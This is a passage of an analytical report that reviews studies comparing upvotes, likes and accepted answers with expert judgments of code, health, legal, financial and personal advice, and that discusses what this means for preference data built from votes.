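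Few people acted on the comments. In a sample of 669 obsolete answers, users had updated 20.5% and added a new answer to the thread in 6.3% of cases, after an average of 118 days. Askers had accepted 44.1% of the flagged answers, and the researchers found no asker who had moved the accepted mark to another answer.

A sample of flagged answers can't show how many others are obsolete, but the researchers checked one type of answer more thoroughly. Internet standards appear in numbered documents called RFCs, and a public list identifies those that newer ones have replaced. Of 21,591 answers that cited an RFC, 10,793 cited one that was no longer current, and users had updated only 611 of these.

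In the sample that the researchers read, 63.8% of the obsolete answers still worked, at least for people with older software, although there was usually a better option. Someone who maintains a ten-year-old program may be right to upvote an answer that would mislead someone starting a new one, and the answer's score combines votes from both groups.

Experts' standards also change. Chen and colleagues treated TLS 1.1 as secure in 2019, but the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the standard, retired it in 2021. Some of the answers Chen and colleagues labelled secure would fail an audit by current standards, even if their scores had not changed.

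### Code that runs and code that is safe to use

The audits examine several qualities of code that are easy to confuse because a snippet may have one and lack the others. Faults in these qualities become visible at different times.

| Quality | Example of a fault | When a user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| It runs | The code uses a command that doesn't exist | On the first try |
| It is robust | The code assumes that a file is there | When the file is missing |
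| It is current | A newer version of a library has dropped a command | After upgrading the library |
| It is secure | The code accepts any certificate | After an attack, and perhaps not even then |

There is some evidence that users notice when code doesn't run. Among users who flagged obsolete answers, askers were more likely than others to report an error from running the code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues think this is because askers are more likely to have tried it. Users who had not previously taken part in the thread flagged more of the obsolete answers than askers did (38.2% against 20.5%), so some faults were reported only when someone new read the thread.

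Programmers often repair other faults after copying the code, and the repairs don't affect the score. In *Analyzing and Supporting Adaptation of Online Code Examples*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) compared Stack Overflow snippets with similar code in GitHub projects and found that programmers had often added checks for invalid input or code to handle errors. In 629 cases, the GitHub code included a link to the Stack Overflow post, which is good evidence that someone had copied it. These snippets had a median score of 16, compared with 1 for a larger set that only resembled later GitHub code. Popular snippets may therefore be useful starting points even when they are not safe to use unchanged, and programmers who upvote a snippet after fixing it are approving it as a starting point.

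Some programmers don't know what to fix in a snippet. Zhang, Yang and colleagues asked 16 programmers to adapt snippets, sometimes with a tool that showed how others had changed similar code. The programmers paid more attention to safety when they had the tool, for example by adding a check, and made more superficial changes, such as renaming variables, when they didn't. Programmers like these could test whether a snippet ran, but they might not think to test it with invalid input.

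The audits are stronger evidence that votes are a poor guide to security than that votes identify code that runs, because none of these teams ran the code in the answers and compared the results with the vote scores.

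## Audits of popular health answers

Programmers can run the code they copy, but someone who asks online about a rash or an elderly parent's dizziness seldom has such a quick test. The theory therefore predicts that crowd approval will be a weaker guide to correct health advice than to working code. Many people who ask health questions, unlike most who ask about Java, are also frightened or lonely and want comfort as well as facts, and readers may approve of an answer for providing either.

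### Best answers on Yahoo! Answers

Yahoo! Answers was a general question-and-answer site where askers could choose one reply as the best answer. In *Quality and clarity of health information on Q&A sites*, Chu, Huang and colleagues (2018) had registered nurses and library professionals judge 238 health answers from the site, 126 in English and 112 in Chinese. The judges assessed accuracy, completeness, relevance, readability, verifiability, professional advice, usefulness and freedom from commercial content. They found that 46% of the answers were of poor quality. Users' choices of best answer matched the health professionals' choices 60% of the time, and Chu and colleagues conclude that many users could not adequately tell good answers from bad ones.

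Whether 60% is low depends on how many answers each question had. In *Cross-Cultural Quality Comparison of Online Health Information for Elderly Care*, Wong and Chu (2014) describe what appear to be the same 238 answers, which they say came from 60 questions about the health of elderly people. That is about four answers per question, so a random pick would match the professionals' favourite at least 25% of the time. The true baseline is probably higher, because questions with few answers raise the average chance of a match more than questions with many answers lower it. If half the questions had two answers and half had six, for example, the baseline would be 33%. Agreement on the top answer was therefore roughly twice what chance would produce.

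Askers could have reached 60% by recognising the professionals' favourite in some threads and picking at random in the rest. With a baseline of 25%, they would have to recognise it in 47% of threads (0.47 + 0.53 × 0.25 ≈ 0.60), and with a baseline of 33%, in 40%. Sixty questions is a small sample, and the margin of error is at least 12 percentage points either way, but even the bottom of that range is well above chance.

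An asker who missed the professionals' favourite may still have chosen a good answer, since a thread can have several. The published figures allow only a rough estimate of how often askers chose a poor one. If 46% of answers are poor and they are spread evenly over the threads, a typical thread has about two poor answers, nearly always among the three that the professionals did not pick. An asker who chose at random from those three would get a poor answer about 60% of the time. On these assumptions, about 24% of the answers that askers chose as best would be poor (0.4 × 0.6), compared with 46% of all answers. Reading only the best answer would therefore have been safer than picking a reply at random, but the risk of getting a poor answer would still have been considerable.

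Askers did better here than in the Java audit, where accepted answers were insecure as often as the rest. But Chen and colleagues judged only security, whereas accuracy was one of the nurses' eight criteria. Askers can judge relevance, readability and usefulness fairly well, so they and the nurses may often have preferred the same clear and relevant answer, even if the askers couldn't tell which answer was the most accurate. The nurses may also have disagreed about which answer was best, which would make 60% a better result than it seems.

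### Top diagnoses on Reddit

Chu and colleagues had professionals judge the answers that askers did not choose, while dermatologists who audited Reddit looked only at top-voted answers. In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 150 posts from r/SkinCareAddiction, a subreddit with about 1.5 million users, and 150 from r/DermatologyQuestions, a much smaller one for people seeking a professional diagnosis. Each post included a photograph and a request for a diagnosis. For each post, the researchers took the most upvoted comment that offered a diagnosis.

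For each post, three dermatologists each viewed a slide with the photograph, the asker's description and the comment, wrote down their own diagnosis, and rated the comment from 1 to 5. The mean rating was 3.28 for accuracy and 3.30 for appropriateness. On a separate scale, where 5 meant highly misleading or potentially dangerous, the mean was 2.33. In 93 of the 300 posts (31%), the comment named a diagnosis that none of the three dermatologists gave. Mean accuracy was almost the same in the two subreddits (3.25 and 3.32), although r/DermatologyQuestions had at least one commenter the moderators had verified as a dermatologist.

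All three dermatologists gave the same diagnosis for only 52.3% of the posts, although their mean confidence was 4 out of 5. Poor photographs and short descriptions probably contributed to the disagreement. Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which five dermatologists agreed on 79% of cases when working from photographs sent by other clinicians.

This makes the 31% hard to interpret, because a fourth dermatologist would also have matched none of the other three on some posts. How often depends on how dermatologists disagree, and the data fit two very different possibilities. Suppose first that 36% of the photographs are unmistakable and dermatologists split evenly between two diagnoses on the rest. All three would then agree on about 52% of posts, as they did, and a fourth would match at least one of them on 92%, far more than the top comments' 69%. Now suppose that 45%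 of the photographs are unmistakable, and that on the rest each dermatologist has an even chance of naming the most likely diagnosis and otherwise names one that nobody else does. All three would again agree on about 52% of posts, but a fourth would match at least one of them on only 69%, the same as the top comments.

The slides may also have made the comments look better than they were. A dermatologist who is unsure about a blurry photograph and reads "perioral dermatitis" beneath it may be more likely to settle on that diagnosis. Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the graders had little reason to trust the comments. The researchers could have avoided the problem by asking graders for a diagnosis before showing them the comment.

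A more important limit is that nobody graded the lower-ranked comments, so the audit can't show whether voters picked the better diagnoses. Also, if the highest-scoring comment in a thread offered no diagnosis, the researchers skipped it and graded the highest-scoring comment that did. Yet "get this looked at" would often have been sound advice, since the dermatologists recommended a visit to a dermatologist in 88.6% of their assessments.

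Votes may matter more on these subreddits than on some other sites because of the rules on reporting. Users are asked to report harmful advice, but "well-intended but incorrect advice should not be reported". A wrong diagnosis offered in good faith therefore stays up, and readers can warn others only by downvoting it or replying.

### Whole threads on three forums

The most favourable of these audits is also the smallest. For *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) chose 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, the British parenting forum Mumsnet and the health site Patient. They asked eight doctors and nine people without medical qualifications to rate each thread as a whole. The assessors scored accuracy, completeness, how sensible the replies were, whether a reader would act appropriately and how useful the asker would find the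 thread, each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), so a thread's total could range from 5 to 25.

| Total (lower is better) | Complete assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 25 | 32% |
| 11 to 15 | 38 | 49% |
| 16 to 20 | 12 | 15% |
| 21 to 25 | 3 | 4% |

Cole and colleagues count the top two rows as high or reasonably high quality and conclude that good threads outnumber bad ones by about four to one. This is a generous reading of the second row, because middle marks on all five criteria add up to 15, and ten of the 38 assessments in that row have exactly that total. The marks for accuracy alone are still fairly encouraging. Doctors gave 58 of them, and only eight (14%) were in the worst two categories, six of them for threads about chickenpox.

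Much of the result depends on a few people. One retired general practitioner rated all 25 threads and so supplied almost a third of the assessments. Only two doctors rated the HIV threads, because the charity the researchers had approached to find patients did not reply. The researchers also chose the threads themselves, by reading search results for questions they thought a doctor could have answered.

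Doctors who read the same thread sometimes disagreed widely. A parent on Reddit posted a photograph of a child's spots and asked whether it was chickenpox. Four doctors gave the thread totals of 13, 18, 18 and 23. On Mumsnet, a parent asked whether five months was too young to expose a baby to chickenpox deliberately, and three doctors gave totals of 10, 15 and 23. The doctor who gave 23 thought the thread would lead the parent to do something dangerous. But the parent ended the discussion by concluding that the ideal age for exposure was two to six years, apparently persuaded by the replies that advised against exposing the baby.

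The Mumsnet thread also shows that a rating of a whole thread can hide differences between its replies. Some parents replied that exposure would do little harm, and others called it dangerous. A person who read them all got a reasonable picture, because the better replies corrected the worse ones, but someone who stopped at the first reply might have got either message. Cole and colleagues did not look at votes, so their ratings do not show which replies readers favoured. A thread with one dangerous reply at 50 points and four sensible ones at 5 points each could earn a decent overall rating, but preference pairs based on those votes would rank the dangerous reply above every sensible one.

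### How researchers score health articles and videos

Many more studies compare popularity and quality for health articles and videos, where likes and views take the place of votes. These studies seldom check each claim. Most use one or more of three standard instruments. *Assessing the accuracy and usefulness of YouTube videos* (Ahmet, Balci and colleagues, 2025) gives their full wording.

| Instrument | What raters assess | Scale |
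|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | Clear aims, named and dated sources, balance, and whether the piece explains the benefits, risks and alternatives of a treatment | 16 questions, each from 1 to 5 |
| JAMA criteria | Whether the piece names its authors, lists its sources, discloses who paid for it and gives dates | 4 points |
| Global Quality Score | Flow, coverage of the important topics and usefulness to patients | 1 to 5 |

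The 16 DISCERN questions and the four *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) criteria don't measure whether claims are true. An article recommending a useless herbal tea could score well on both if it named its author, gave references, mentioned side effects and listed other treatments. A reply telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance at once would score badly, although it might save the person's life. Both instruments are also poorly suited to short videos. DISCERN was designed for written information, and *Acute Knee Injury-Related TikTok Videos Are Frequently Inaccurate* acknowledges that nobody has formally validated it for video.

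Well-sourced advice may nevertheless tend to be more accurate. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Assessment of Hypertension Treatment–Related Information on WeChat*, using 130 articles from the Chinese social media platform. They scored each article with DISCERN and scored its content against the national guidelines for treating high blood pressure. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.58. The researchers take this as a sign that the instruments validate each other, but half of the content score was for completeness, measured by how many of six treatment topics an article covered. A longer article has more room to cover those topics and to discuss risks and alternatives, so length could explain some of the correlation.

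*A quality analysis of thyroid cancer videos available on TikTok* was less reassuring, finding no correlation between DISCERN scores and scores for content. In *The quality of evidence of and engagement with video medical claims*, Kang (2025) graded the evidence behind medical claims in 309 YouTube videos about cancer and diabetes. All the videos came from clinicians, but the claim had very little or no evidence behind it in 62.5% of them and high-quality evidence in only 19.7%. According to epocrates' *Clinician-created health videos often lack solid evidence* (2026), scores from the usual instruments were only weakly related to the strength of the evidence. A claim without good evidence may still be true, but Kang's grades are much closer to an expert rating of correctness than DISCERN scores are.

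### Likes, views and quality scores

Yang and colleagues found no significant correlation between likes or views and either of their quality scores. With 130 articles, they could have missed a weak correlation. The typical article also had only about ten likes, so a few readers could change its rank.

Studies of health videos have found correlations between likes and quality that range from strongly negative to strongly positive. *Evaluating the reliability and educational quality of YouTube™ and TikTok™ videos*, about a type of dental implant, found a strong negative correlation. *Stratified and combined analysis of the quality of lumbar spinal stenosis–related videos*, about a narrowing of the lower spine, found practically no correlation. *The quality and reliability of short videos about depression on TikTok (Douyin)* found a modest positive one. *Evaluating the quality and reliability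 of radiation dermatitis related videos*, about skin damage from radiotherapy, and *Assessing the accuracy and educational value of YouTube videos*, about a technique for regional anaesthesia, both found strong positive correlations. The table also includes correlations from Ahmet and colleagues' study of laser eye surgery videos and from *Investigating Topical Steroid Withdrawal Videos on TikTok* (Haddad, Abou Shahla and Saade, 2024), about the symptoms some people report after they stop using steroid creams.

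| Subject of the videos | Likes and DISCERN | Likes and Global Quality Score | Likes and JAMA criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid withdrawal | -0.05 | -0.07 | -0.03 |
| Laser eye surgery | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Lumbar spinal stenosis | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Depression | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Anaesthesia technique | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Radiation dermatitis | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.57 to 0.65 | 0.18 to 0.26 |
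| Dental implants | -0.25 | -0.50 | -0.82 |

The ranges for radiation dermatitis cover comments, saves and shares as well as likes. Some of the studies used a shorter version of DISCERN.

The conclusion can depend on which instrument is used to score quality. Viewers of the radiation dermatitis videos strongly preferred the better ones as scored by DISCERN, but showed hardly any preference for quality as scored by the JAMA criteria. The implant videos with more likes were much worse at naming their authors and sources, but only slightly worse on DISCERN. Results can also differ by platform. *Quality and reliability assessment of systemic lupus erythematosus related health information* reports that several measures of quality fell as engagement rose on TikTok, while most rose with it on Bilibili, another Chinese video site.

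The audience may explain the result for the anaesthesia technique. Few patients have a reason to watch a demonstration of a nerve block, so many of the people who liked these videos were probably clinicians who could judge them. This would fit the theory, in which experts can see a quality that is hidden from most viewers. But the study covered only 36 videos, and nobody recorded who watched them.

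Even a positive correlation between quality and likes may be weak evidence that viewers can judge quality. For the eye surgery videos, the Global Quality Score had a correlation of 0.27 with likes, but it also had a correlation of 0.25 with dislikes. Likes and dislikes had a correlation of 0.94 with each other, so both mainly reflected how many people had watched. The same problem arises when researchers pool the scores of busy and quiet threads.

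Haddad and colleagues' data have a different weakness. In their sample of 100 videos, better videos tended to have more views (a correlation of 0.32 with DISCERN) but not more likes. However, one video had 33.9 million of the 49 million likes, and it could largely determine the result for likes unless the researchers correlated ranks. They also chose their sample from TikTok's list of top videos, which leaves out the unpopular videos needed for a fair comparison.

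Views are a weaker sign of approval than likes, since people decide to watch a video before they know how good it is, but view counts show which advice reaches people. According to epocrates, the videos in Kang's sample whose claims had the weakest evidence drew about 35% more views than those with the strongest.

Taken together, these studies give no reason to treat likes as a general sign of quality, but they don't show that viewers prefer bad advice either. They are also less relevant to voting than the audits of forums, because none of them compared the likes on two answers to the same question.

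### Medical information mixed with emotional support

Chu and colleagues suggest that health answers are unreliable partly because they combine medical information with social support. They write that both are important but not always compatible, and that presenting support as objective medical information can be dangerous. "I had the same thing and I was fine" may comfort someone with a new breast lump, but it is not a reason to delay a scan.

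Readers seem to reward support. Chen and Zhang (2026) summarise their review of research on these sites in *What is the Landscape of Health-Related Information on Q&A Platforms?* They report that people trusted answers from health professionals, especially those with evidence or detailed explanations, but often trusted compassionate answers more, even when these were not the most accurate. Reassurance sometimes outweighed scientific evidence in discussions of vaccines, cancer, mental health and reproductive health. *Assessment of the reliability and quality of breast cancer related videos* explains a weak negative correlation between quality and likes in a similar way, suggesting that ordinary viewers find professional videos hard to follow and would rather watch patients describe their experiences. Users may also have lower standards than professionals. In *Quality of health answers in social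 Q&A* (2012), librarians and nurses rated answers lower than users did on most criteria.

Fu (2025), in *Enhancing vaccine communication in social Q&A*, measured what predicts whether an asker accepts an answer on Medical Sciences Stack Exchange, a sister site of Stack Overflow. The site encourages professional information and generally discourages emotional support and too much personal experience, so a preference for support should be harder to detect there. Fu coded 875 answers to questions about vaccines for 11 features and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changes the odds of acceptance when the others stay the same. The odds are the probability that the asker accepts an answer divided by the probability that the asker doesn't.

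Askers had accepted 37% of the answers. The last column applies each odds ratio to an answer that would otherwise have that average chance.

| Feature of the answer | Odds ratio | Chance of acceptance with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Describes personal experience | 1.48 | 46% |
| Recognises the asker's concern | 1.33 | 44% |
| Cites one more source of data | 1.31 | 43% |
| Recommends an action | 1.26 | 42% |
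| Cites one more piece of research | 1.20 | 41% |
| Comes from a self-declared health professional | 1.20 | 41% |

Of the six predictors, personal experience was the strongest and a profession in health care was one of the weakest. But the gap between them is only borderline statistically significant, and Fu cites an earlier study that points the other way. In that study, by Sharon and colleagues (2020), answers from self-declared health professionals were twice as likely as others to become the best answer. Askers also rewarded data and research, so they were not simply choosing comfort over evidence.

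Fu did not grade the answers for accuracy. An answer that describes the writer's sore arm after a vaccination may be correct, and acknowledging an asker's concern can be the best way to correct a false belief. The results show that askers responded to more than medical content, but not that this led them to accept less accurate medical advice.

One thread that Cole and colleagues studied shows how much an answer's rating depends on its purpose. A Reddit user with HIV and a tendency to depression asked how others coped. One doctor gave the thread the lowest mark for completeness because no reply had encouraged the user to seek professional help, while another rated it more favourably. The replies may have been just the peer support the user wanted, but encouragement to seek help was the most important medical advice for someone at risk of serious depression.

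Chu and colleagues propose that sites should separate medical advice from social support. Professionals could then check the advice strictly, while people could still comfort each other without having their comments checked for accuracy. A site might put advice and support in separate sections under each question, or let readers vote separately for "this is correct" and "this helped me cope". Separate votes would at least show which of the two readers meant, but they would not make readers better at judging a diagnosis.

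It would also be difficult to decide which section some sentences belong in. "It's nothing to worry about" and "you couldn't have caught this earlier" are comforting because they are medical claims. If moderators moved every such sentence to the medical section, little reassurance would remain in the other, but if they didn't, the claims that readers most want to believe would go unchecked. Fu's results suggest that rules alone would not keep the two sections separate, since askers on a site that discourages personal stories were still more likely to accept answers that contained them.

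## Audits of popular legal, money and personal advice

Researchers have audited popular answers about law, money and personal problems less thoroughly than medical ones. Lawyers, economists and counsellors also often have less to go on when judging an answer than doctors, who can consult guidelines and may eventually learn what was wrong with the patient. No known study compares votes with lawyers' ratings across the answers in a legal thread, but there is some evidence about how good the advice is and what lawyers think an answer should contain.

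### Legal advice from strangers in Ontario

In *Crowdsourcing Justice*, Dylag (2023), a legal scholar at Dalhousie University in Canada, asked whether Reddit could help people who can't afford a lawyer. Dylag studied discussions in nine subreddits about legal problems in Ontario, including disputes over jobs, families and housing. Daniele (2023) summarises the results on a law firm's blog in *Pitfalls of crowdsourced legal services from social media platforms*. Dylag found the advice "overwhelmingly below" the standard of a licensed lawyer or paralegal. Threads contained contradictory comments, and readers had to work out which were helpful and which were misleading.

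Daniele does not report how many answers were accurate or useful, or how accuracy and usefulness compared with votes, so it is unclear whether voters raised the helpful comments to the top.

It may also be wrong to judge advice by a lawyer's standard when the people asking would otherwise get no help. In the doctoral dissertation *Measuring Access to Civil Justice* (2021), Dylag argued that asking Reddit for legal research and advice improves access to justice, despite legitimate concerns about the practice. According to Daniele, Dylag concluded in a later study that Reddit could spread sound legal information if users read critically and checked the sources. But users who can do this have the least need for votes to guide them.

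*Using Social Media as a Tool to Inform Person-Centred Justice* (Dylag, 2025) analysed 441 Reddit conversations from 11 Ontario subreddits. It recorded what commenters told people to do but didn't rate the accuracy of the advice.

| Type of problem | Conversations | Share in which commenters advised speaking to a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 193 | 11.4% |
| Employment | 142 | 78.7% |
| Family | 106 | 52.8% |

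Commenters on employment problems often recommended a lawyer, even though many thought one would cost more than the claim was worth. When a worker asked about three days' unpaid wages, commenters generally thought it better to look for a new job than to go to court over $300. This may be sensible advice, but it doesn't address whether the employer owed the money. A lawyer might rate the replies much lower for legal correctness than for practical sense.

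In the housing conversations, none of the commenters told a tenant to contact Ontario's Rental Housing Enforcement Unit, which can investigate landlords and issue fines. Voters can only rank the answers people post, so even if they had ranked every thread exactly as a lawyer would (a rank correlation of 1), tenants would not have learned about the unit from the threads.

### Why law is hard for a crowd

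Laws differ between places, and voters may not live where the asker does. Suppose a tenant lives in a state where landlords have 14 days to return a deposit, but most voters live in states where the limit is 30. The voters may well favour an answer that says 30 days because it matches what they know. A larger crowd would not correct a mistake that most of its members share. Dylag kept to Ontario subreddits partly because provincial law governs most civil disputes in Canada.

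Askers also leave out facts they don't know are important. A lawyer quoted in the University of Washington's *To Advise or Not to Advise* gave the example of someone charged with drunk driving who is in the United States under DACA, a programme that shields from deportation some people who arrived as children. A conviction could lead to deportation, and that risk might completely change how a lawyer would negotiate a plea. If the post doesn't mention the person's immigration status, voters can't take it into account.

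Feedback comes slowly too. Commenters in Dylag's sample said that Ontario's Landlord and Tenant Board, which settles rental disputes, was taking a year or more to hear cases. One said their partner had complained to the labour authorities about more than $10,000 in unpaid wages and was still waiting almost two years later. Someone who follows a popular answer may therefore learn that it was wrong long after readers have stopped voting on it, and by then a deadline for trying something else may have passed.

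### Moderation on r/legaladvice

The subreddit r/legaladvice tries to prevent some of these problems through its rules. According to Vice's *Inside the Reddit Forum Where Panicked People Ask Strangers for Legal Help*, in 2018 it had more than 460,000 subscribers and 21 moderators, about 60% of them lawyers by their own account. Other moderators worked in the police or child protection. Askers had to name their city and state. Moderators deleted comments that were off-topic, abusive or advised people to do something illegal, and they recognised people with a long record of good answers as "quality contributors". This recognition is probably a better sign of expertise than Reddit votes, because many of the moderators know the law.

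The moderators could not check every comment for accuracy, even with the quality contributors' help, but their work would complicate an audit. If lawyers found 90% of the top answers on r/legaladvice to be sound, voters might have chosen well, or moderators might have deleted most of the bad answers before many people could vote on them. Researchers would have to grade the deleted comments as well to find out.

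In Vice's main example of good advice, a woman broke someone's laptop screen by sitting on it at a party. She offered $2,200, the full cost of the laptop, but the owner wanted her to pay for an upgrade. Commenters told her she owed only the cost of repairs or the laptop's depreciated value. She fought the claim in small claims court and later reported paying less than $300. The outcome suggests the advice was right, but people may be more likely to post an update when the news is good. The post was also one of the subreddit's most popular ever, so it isn't a typical case.

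Sometimes the most useful advice is that the asker has a legal problem. Vice cites a 2013 survey in which two-thirds of Americans said they had recently had what researchers call a "civil justice situation", but only 9% of those people described it as legal. For someone who doesn't see their problem as legal, a two-line reply naming the kind of lawyer to see could help more than a long answer about their rights.

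### What lawyers want from an answer

The University of Washington researchers edited questions from r/legaladvice and discussed them in six online workshops with 20 legal experts, including practising lawyers, law professors and two law students. The experts looked at several kinds of reply a chatbot might give, from a refusal or a follow-up question to a detailed answer with specific laws. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), which tested how lay people choose between a lawyer's advice and a language model's, describes the published workshop study as having seven workshops and identifying 25 considerations for using language models safely in law.

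They largely agreed that a chatbot may give general legal information but should leave personal advice to professionals. One thought it should refuse questions such as "could I win a lawsuit". Most wanted it to ask for missing facts, though some worried about the privacy of those details. They also wanted it to acknowledge that further facts could change the answer. They were more comfortable with detailed replies to questions with an objective answer, such as which states have low corporate taxes, than with advice on criminal cases, where plea bargaining can depend on the individual judge.

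The experts were judging chatbots, and might be more lenient towards a person who had been through a similar dispute. Lawyers also have a financial interest in people consulting lawyers. But some of the experts' objections apply to Reddit too, where an anonymous commenter, like a chatbot, has no professional duty to the asker and faces no disciplinary action for bad advice.

Lawyers' standards can also conflict. A list of quality criteria from Stanford Law School includes asking for missing facts and warning of possible mistakes, as the workshop experts recommended. But it also favours answers that are specific to the user's jurisdiction, give steps the user can take and are not too generic. A cautious statement of general principles might satisfy most of the workshop experts but do badly on several of these criteria. Lay voters could judge some of the criteria far better than others.

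| Criterion on the Stanford list | What a lay voter can see |
|---|---|
| Plain language | Whether the answer is easy to follow |
| Empathy | Whether it is kind |
| Asking for missing information | That it asks questions, but not always whether they are the right ones |
| Specific to the jurisdiction | That it names a state, but not whether the law is really that state's |
| Referral to a service | That it names one, but not whether another would be better |
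| Correct deadlines and procedure | Very little, unless the voter has been through the same process |

The evidence of what readers of legal threads reward is only anecdotal. Above the Law's *This Week In Legal Tech* quotes Scott Greenfield, who writes the legal blog Simple Justice, on a lawyer who gave opinions in a subreddit about police misconduct. Greenfield thought most of the opinions were wrong and none entirely accurate, but the community treated the lawyer as an authority. In a thread that Vice describes, someone asked whether they could sue an ex, and the most upvoted reply was "hurting your feelings is not illegal". The reply is funny and usually correct, but the commenter didn't ask what the ex had done, which might have been illegal.

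Careful answers may get fewer votes than confident ones. "Which state are you in?" might be the most responsible first reply to a question about eviction, but it gives other readers little reason to upvote it. If a confident answer gets more votes, a developer who uses the two replies as a preference pair will train the reward model to prefer confidence over checking the facts. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking lawyers to identify threads in which the answer depends on a missing fact, then checking whether replies that ask for it score lower than replies that guess.

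### Popular money rules and economic theory

In *Popular Personal Financial Advice versus the Professors* (2022), the economist James Choi compared the advice in 50 popular personal finance books with the recommendations of academic economic models. The two often disagreed. Choi concluded that some of the books' advice rests on fallacies, but that much of it allows for people's limited willpower and is easy for ordinary people to work out.

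Saving is one example. In standard models, people prefer a fairly steady standard of living, so a trainee doctor who expects to earn far more in ten years should save little now and might even borrow. This assumes that the doctor will start saving once their income rises. Popular books tend to recommend saving a steady share of income from the start, partly to build a habit, on the assumption that many people won't start later.

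Another example is the order in which to pay off debts. In theory, paying off the debt with the highest interest rate first costs the least. Some popular authors recommend starting with the smallest debt, so that the borrower soon has the satisfaction of clearing one. Suppose someone owes $1,000 at 1% interest a month and $4,000 at 2% a month, and can pay $500 a month in total. If we ignore minimum payments, the two methods compare as follows.

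| | Highest rate first | Smallest debt first |
|---|---|---|
| First debt cleared | Month 9 | Month 3 |
| Both debts cleared | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Total interest | $512 | $616 |

Starting with the smallest debt costs this borrower an extra $104. But suppose the borrower chooses the cheaper method, gets discouraged after six months with neither debt cleared, and pays only the interest for the next three months. That would add about $113, more than the method had saved. The popular smallest-first rule is a mistake for someone who would stick to either plan, but it may be better for someone who would stick only to a plan that clears one debt early.

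Whether people stick to such rules for longer is a factual question, and a rule isn't right just because it sounds motivating. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning borrowers to either method and comparing their debts a year or two later. Without such evidence, an economist who marks the rule as wrong and a debt counsellor who marks it as right may just be making different assumptions about the borrower.

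Other popular claims are harder to defend as aids to willpower. Many books advise people to hold fewer shares as they get older, which is often the best choice in standard models too. But the books tend to argue that shares become safe if you hold them for long enough. In the models, young people can take more risk with their savings because their future wages are a fairly steady source of income. The books' argument could therefore mislead someone whose job is insecure. An expert would count the advice as correct only if they rated the recommended action and ignored the reasoning.

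Choi's comparison can't show whether readers favour the sounder of two answers, since a book's sales also depend on marketing and the author's fame. An audit of a finance forum could compare scores within threads, but it would need to state whether experts were rating advice for an ideal borrower or a typical one. An audit based on theory would count votes for paying off the smallest debt first as errors, although voters who had cleared their own debts that way might know more than the economists about what had kept them going.

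### Advice on self-discipline

Finding people qualified to judge personal advice is harder still. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2026), Kumar and colleagues studied r/getdisciplined, a subreddit where more than two million members discuss how to build habits and stop procrastinating. They began with the 1,000 top posts that asked for advice between April 2022 and April 2024, removed unsuitable ones, such as those about self-harm, and randomly chose 50 of the remaining 300. For each post, they took the highest-scoring comment and the one at the 90th percentile, which would rank about tenth in a thread of 100 comments. They also had two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, write replies.

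They recruited 161 raters through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Raters had to say that they worked in at least one of several jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling, personal training or human resources. Each rater read two posts and judged four replies to each without knowing where the replies came from, so each reply received about six ratings. They rated from 1 to 7 how effective, clear, supportive and tailored to the asker each reply seemed, whether it put pleasing the asker above objective advice, and whether they would seek advice from the same source again.

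On average, the raters judged the top comments better than the 90th-percentile comments on all six measures. This is some of the most direct evidence that votes on personal advice agree with the judgment of people outside the forum. The comparison is fairly demanding, because the 90th-percentile comments were popular too. But the researchers had not planned to test it statistically, and it can't show how the raters would have judged comments that voters ignored or disliked.

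The raters preferred both models' replies to the top comments, and did so more strongly when they imagined the asker following the advice for several months. But they were guessing about the long-term effects, and nobody checked whether the askers changed their habits. Advice that seems clear and kind may also seem effective, even if it does no more good than a blunter reply.

Kumar and colleagues call the raters experts but concede that "they may not technically be". The raters reported their own jobs, and the list of jobs was broad. A nutritionist may know a lot about changing eating habits but no more than other people about finishing a dissertation. Raters recruited this way may also have much the same tastes as Reddit's voters. The results could mean that voters judge comments as professionals do, or that two groups of mostly lay people like the same kind of comment. Ratings of the same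 comments by experienced therapists or researchers who study behaviour change would help show which explanation is right.

### When top comments say "leave"

The most popular relationship advice is often to end the relationship. In *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), van Nuenen compared comments on 11,565 r/relationship_advice posts from October 2025 to January 2026 with replies from four inexpensive language models. For each post, van Nuenen used the highest-scoring comment with at least five points and 200 characters, which excluded very short replies such as "dump him".

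A program counted words and phrases about leaving and staying to produce a "leave ratio", which is higher when the advice leans more towards leaving. A ratio of 0.58 doesn't mean that 58% of commenters urged a break-up. To check the word counts, two people compared 50 pairs of human and model replies. Both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favoured leaving in 20 of the pairs, and they always agreed on which reply favoured it more.

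Van Nuenen also looked at 153 posts where at least 70% of the qualifying comments used language about leaving. Many of these posts involved controlling behaviour or infidelity.

| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top comments | 0.58 | 0.87 | 50% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 | 54% |
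| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 | 68% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 | 70% |

The gap between Reddit and the models was widest on the posts where the community was most certain, growing from 0.18 to 0.30 for the closest model. Van Nuenen infers from this that the models hold back from recommending a break-up however clear the situation is. But the models also leaned more towards leaving on those posts, and their ratios rose by about the same proportion as Reddit's.

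Some of the widening also comes from how van Nuenen chose the posts. Selecting threads because their comments favour leaving raises the ratio for top comments in those threads. In another comparison, van Nuenen chose 891 posts because all four models had classified them as involving some kind of harm. The top comments on these posts had a ratio of 0.64 and the models 0.39, a gap of 0.25, which is slightly smaller than the average gap of 0.28 for all posts. The models therefore recommended leaving much less often than Reddit's top comments did, but it isn't clear that the gap was wider in the most serious cases.

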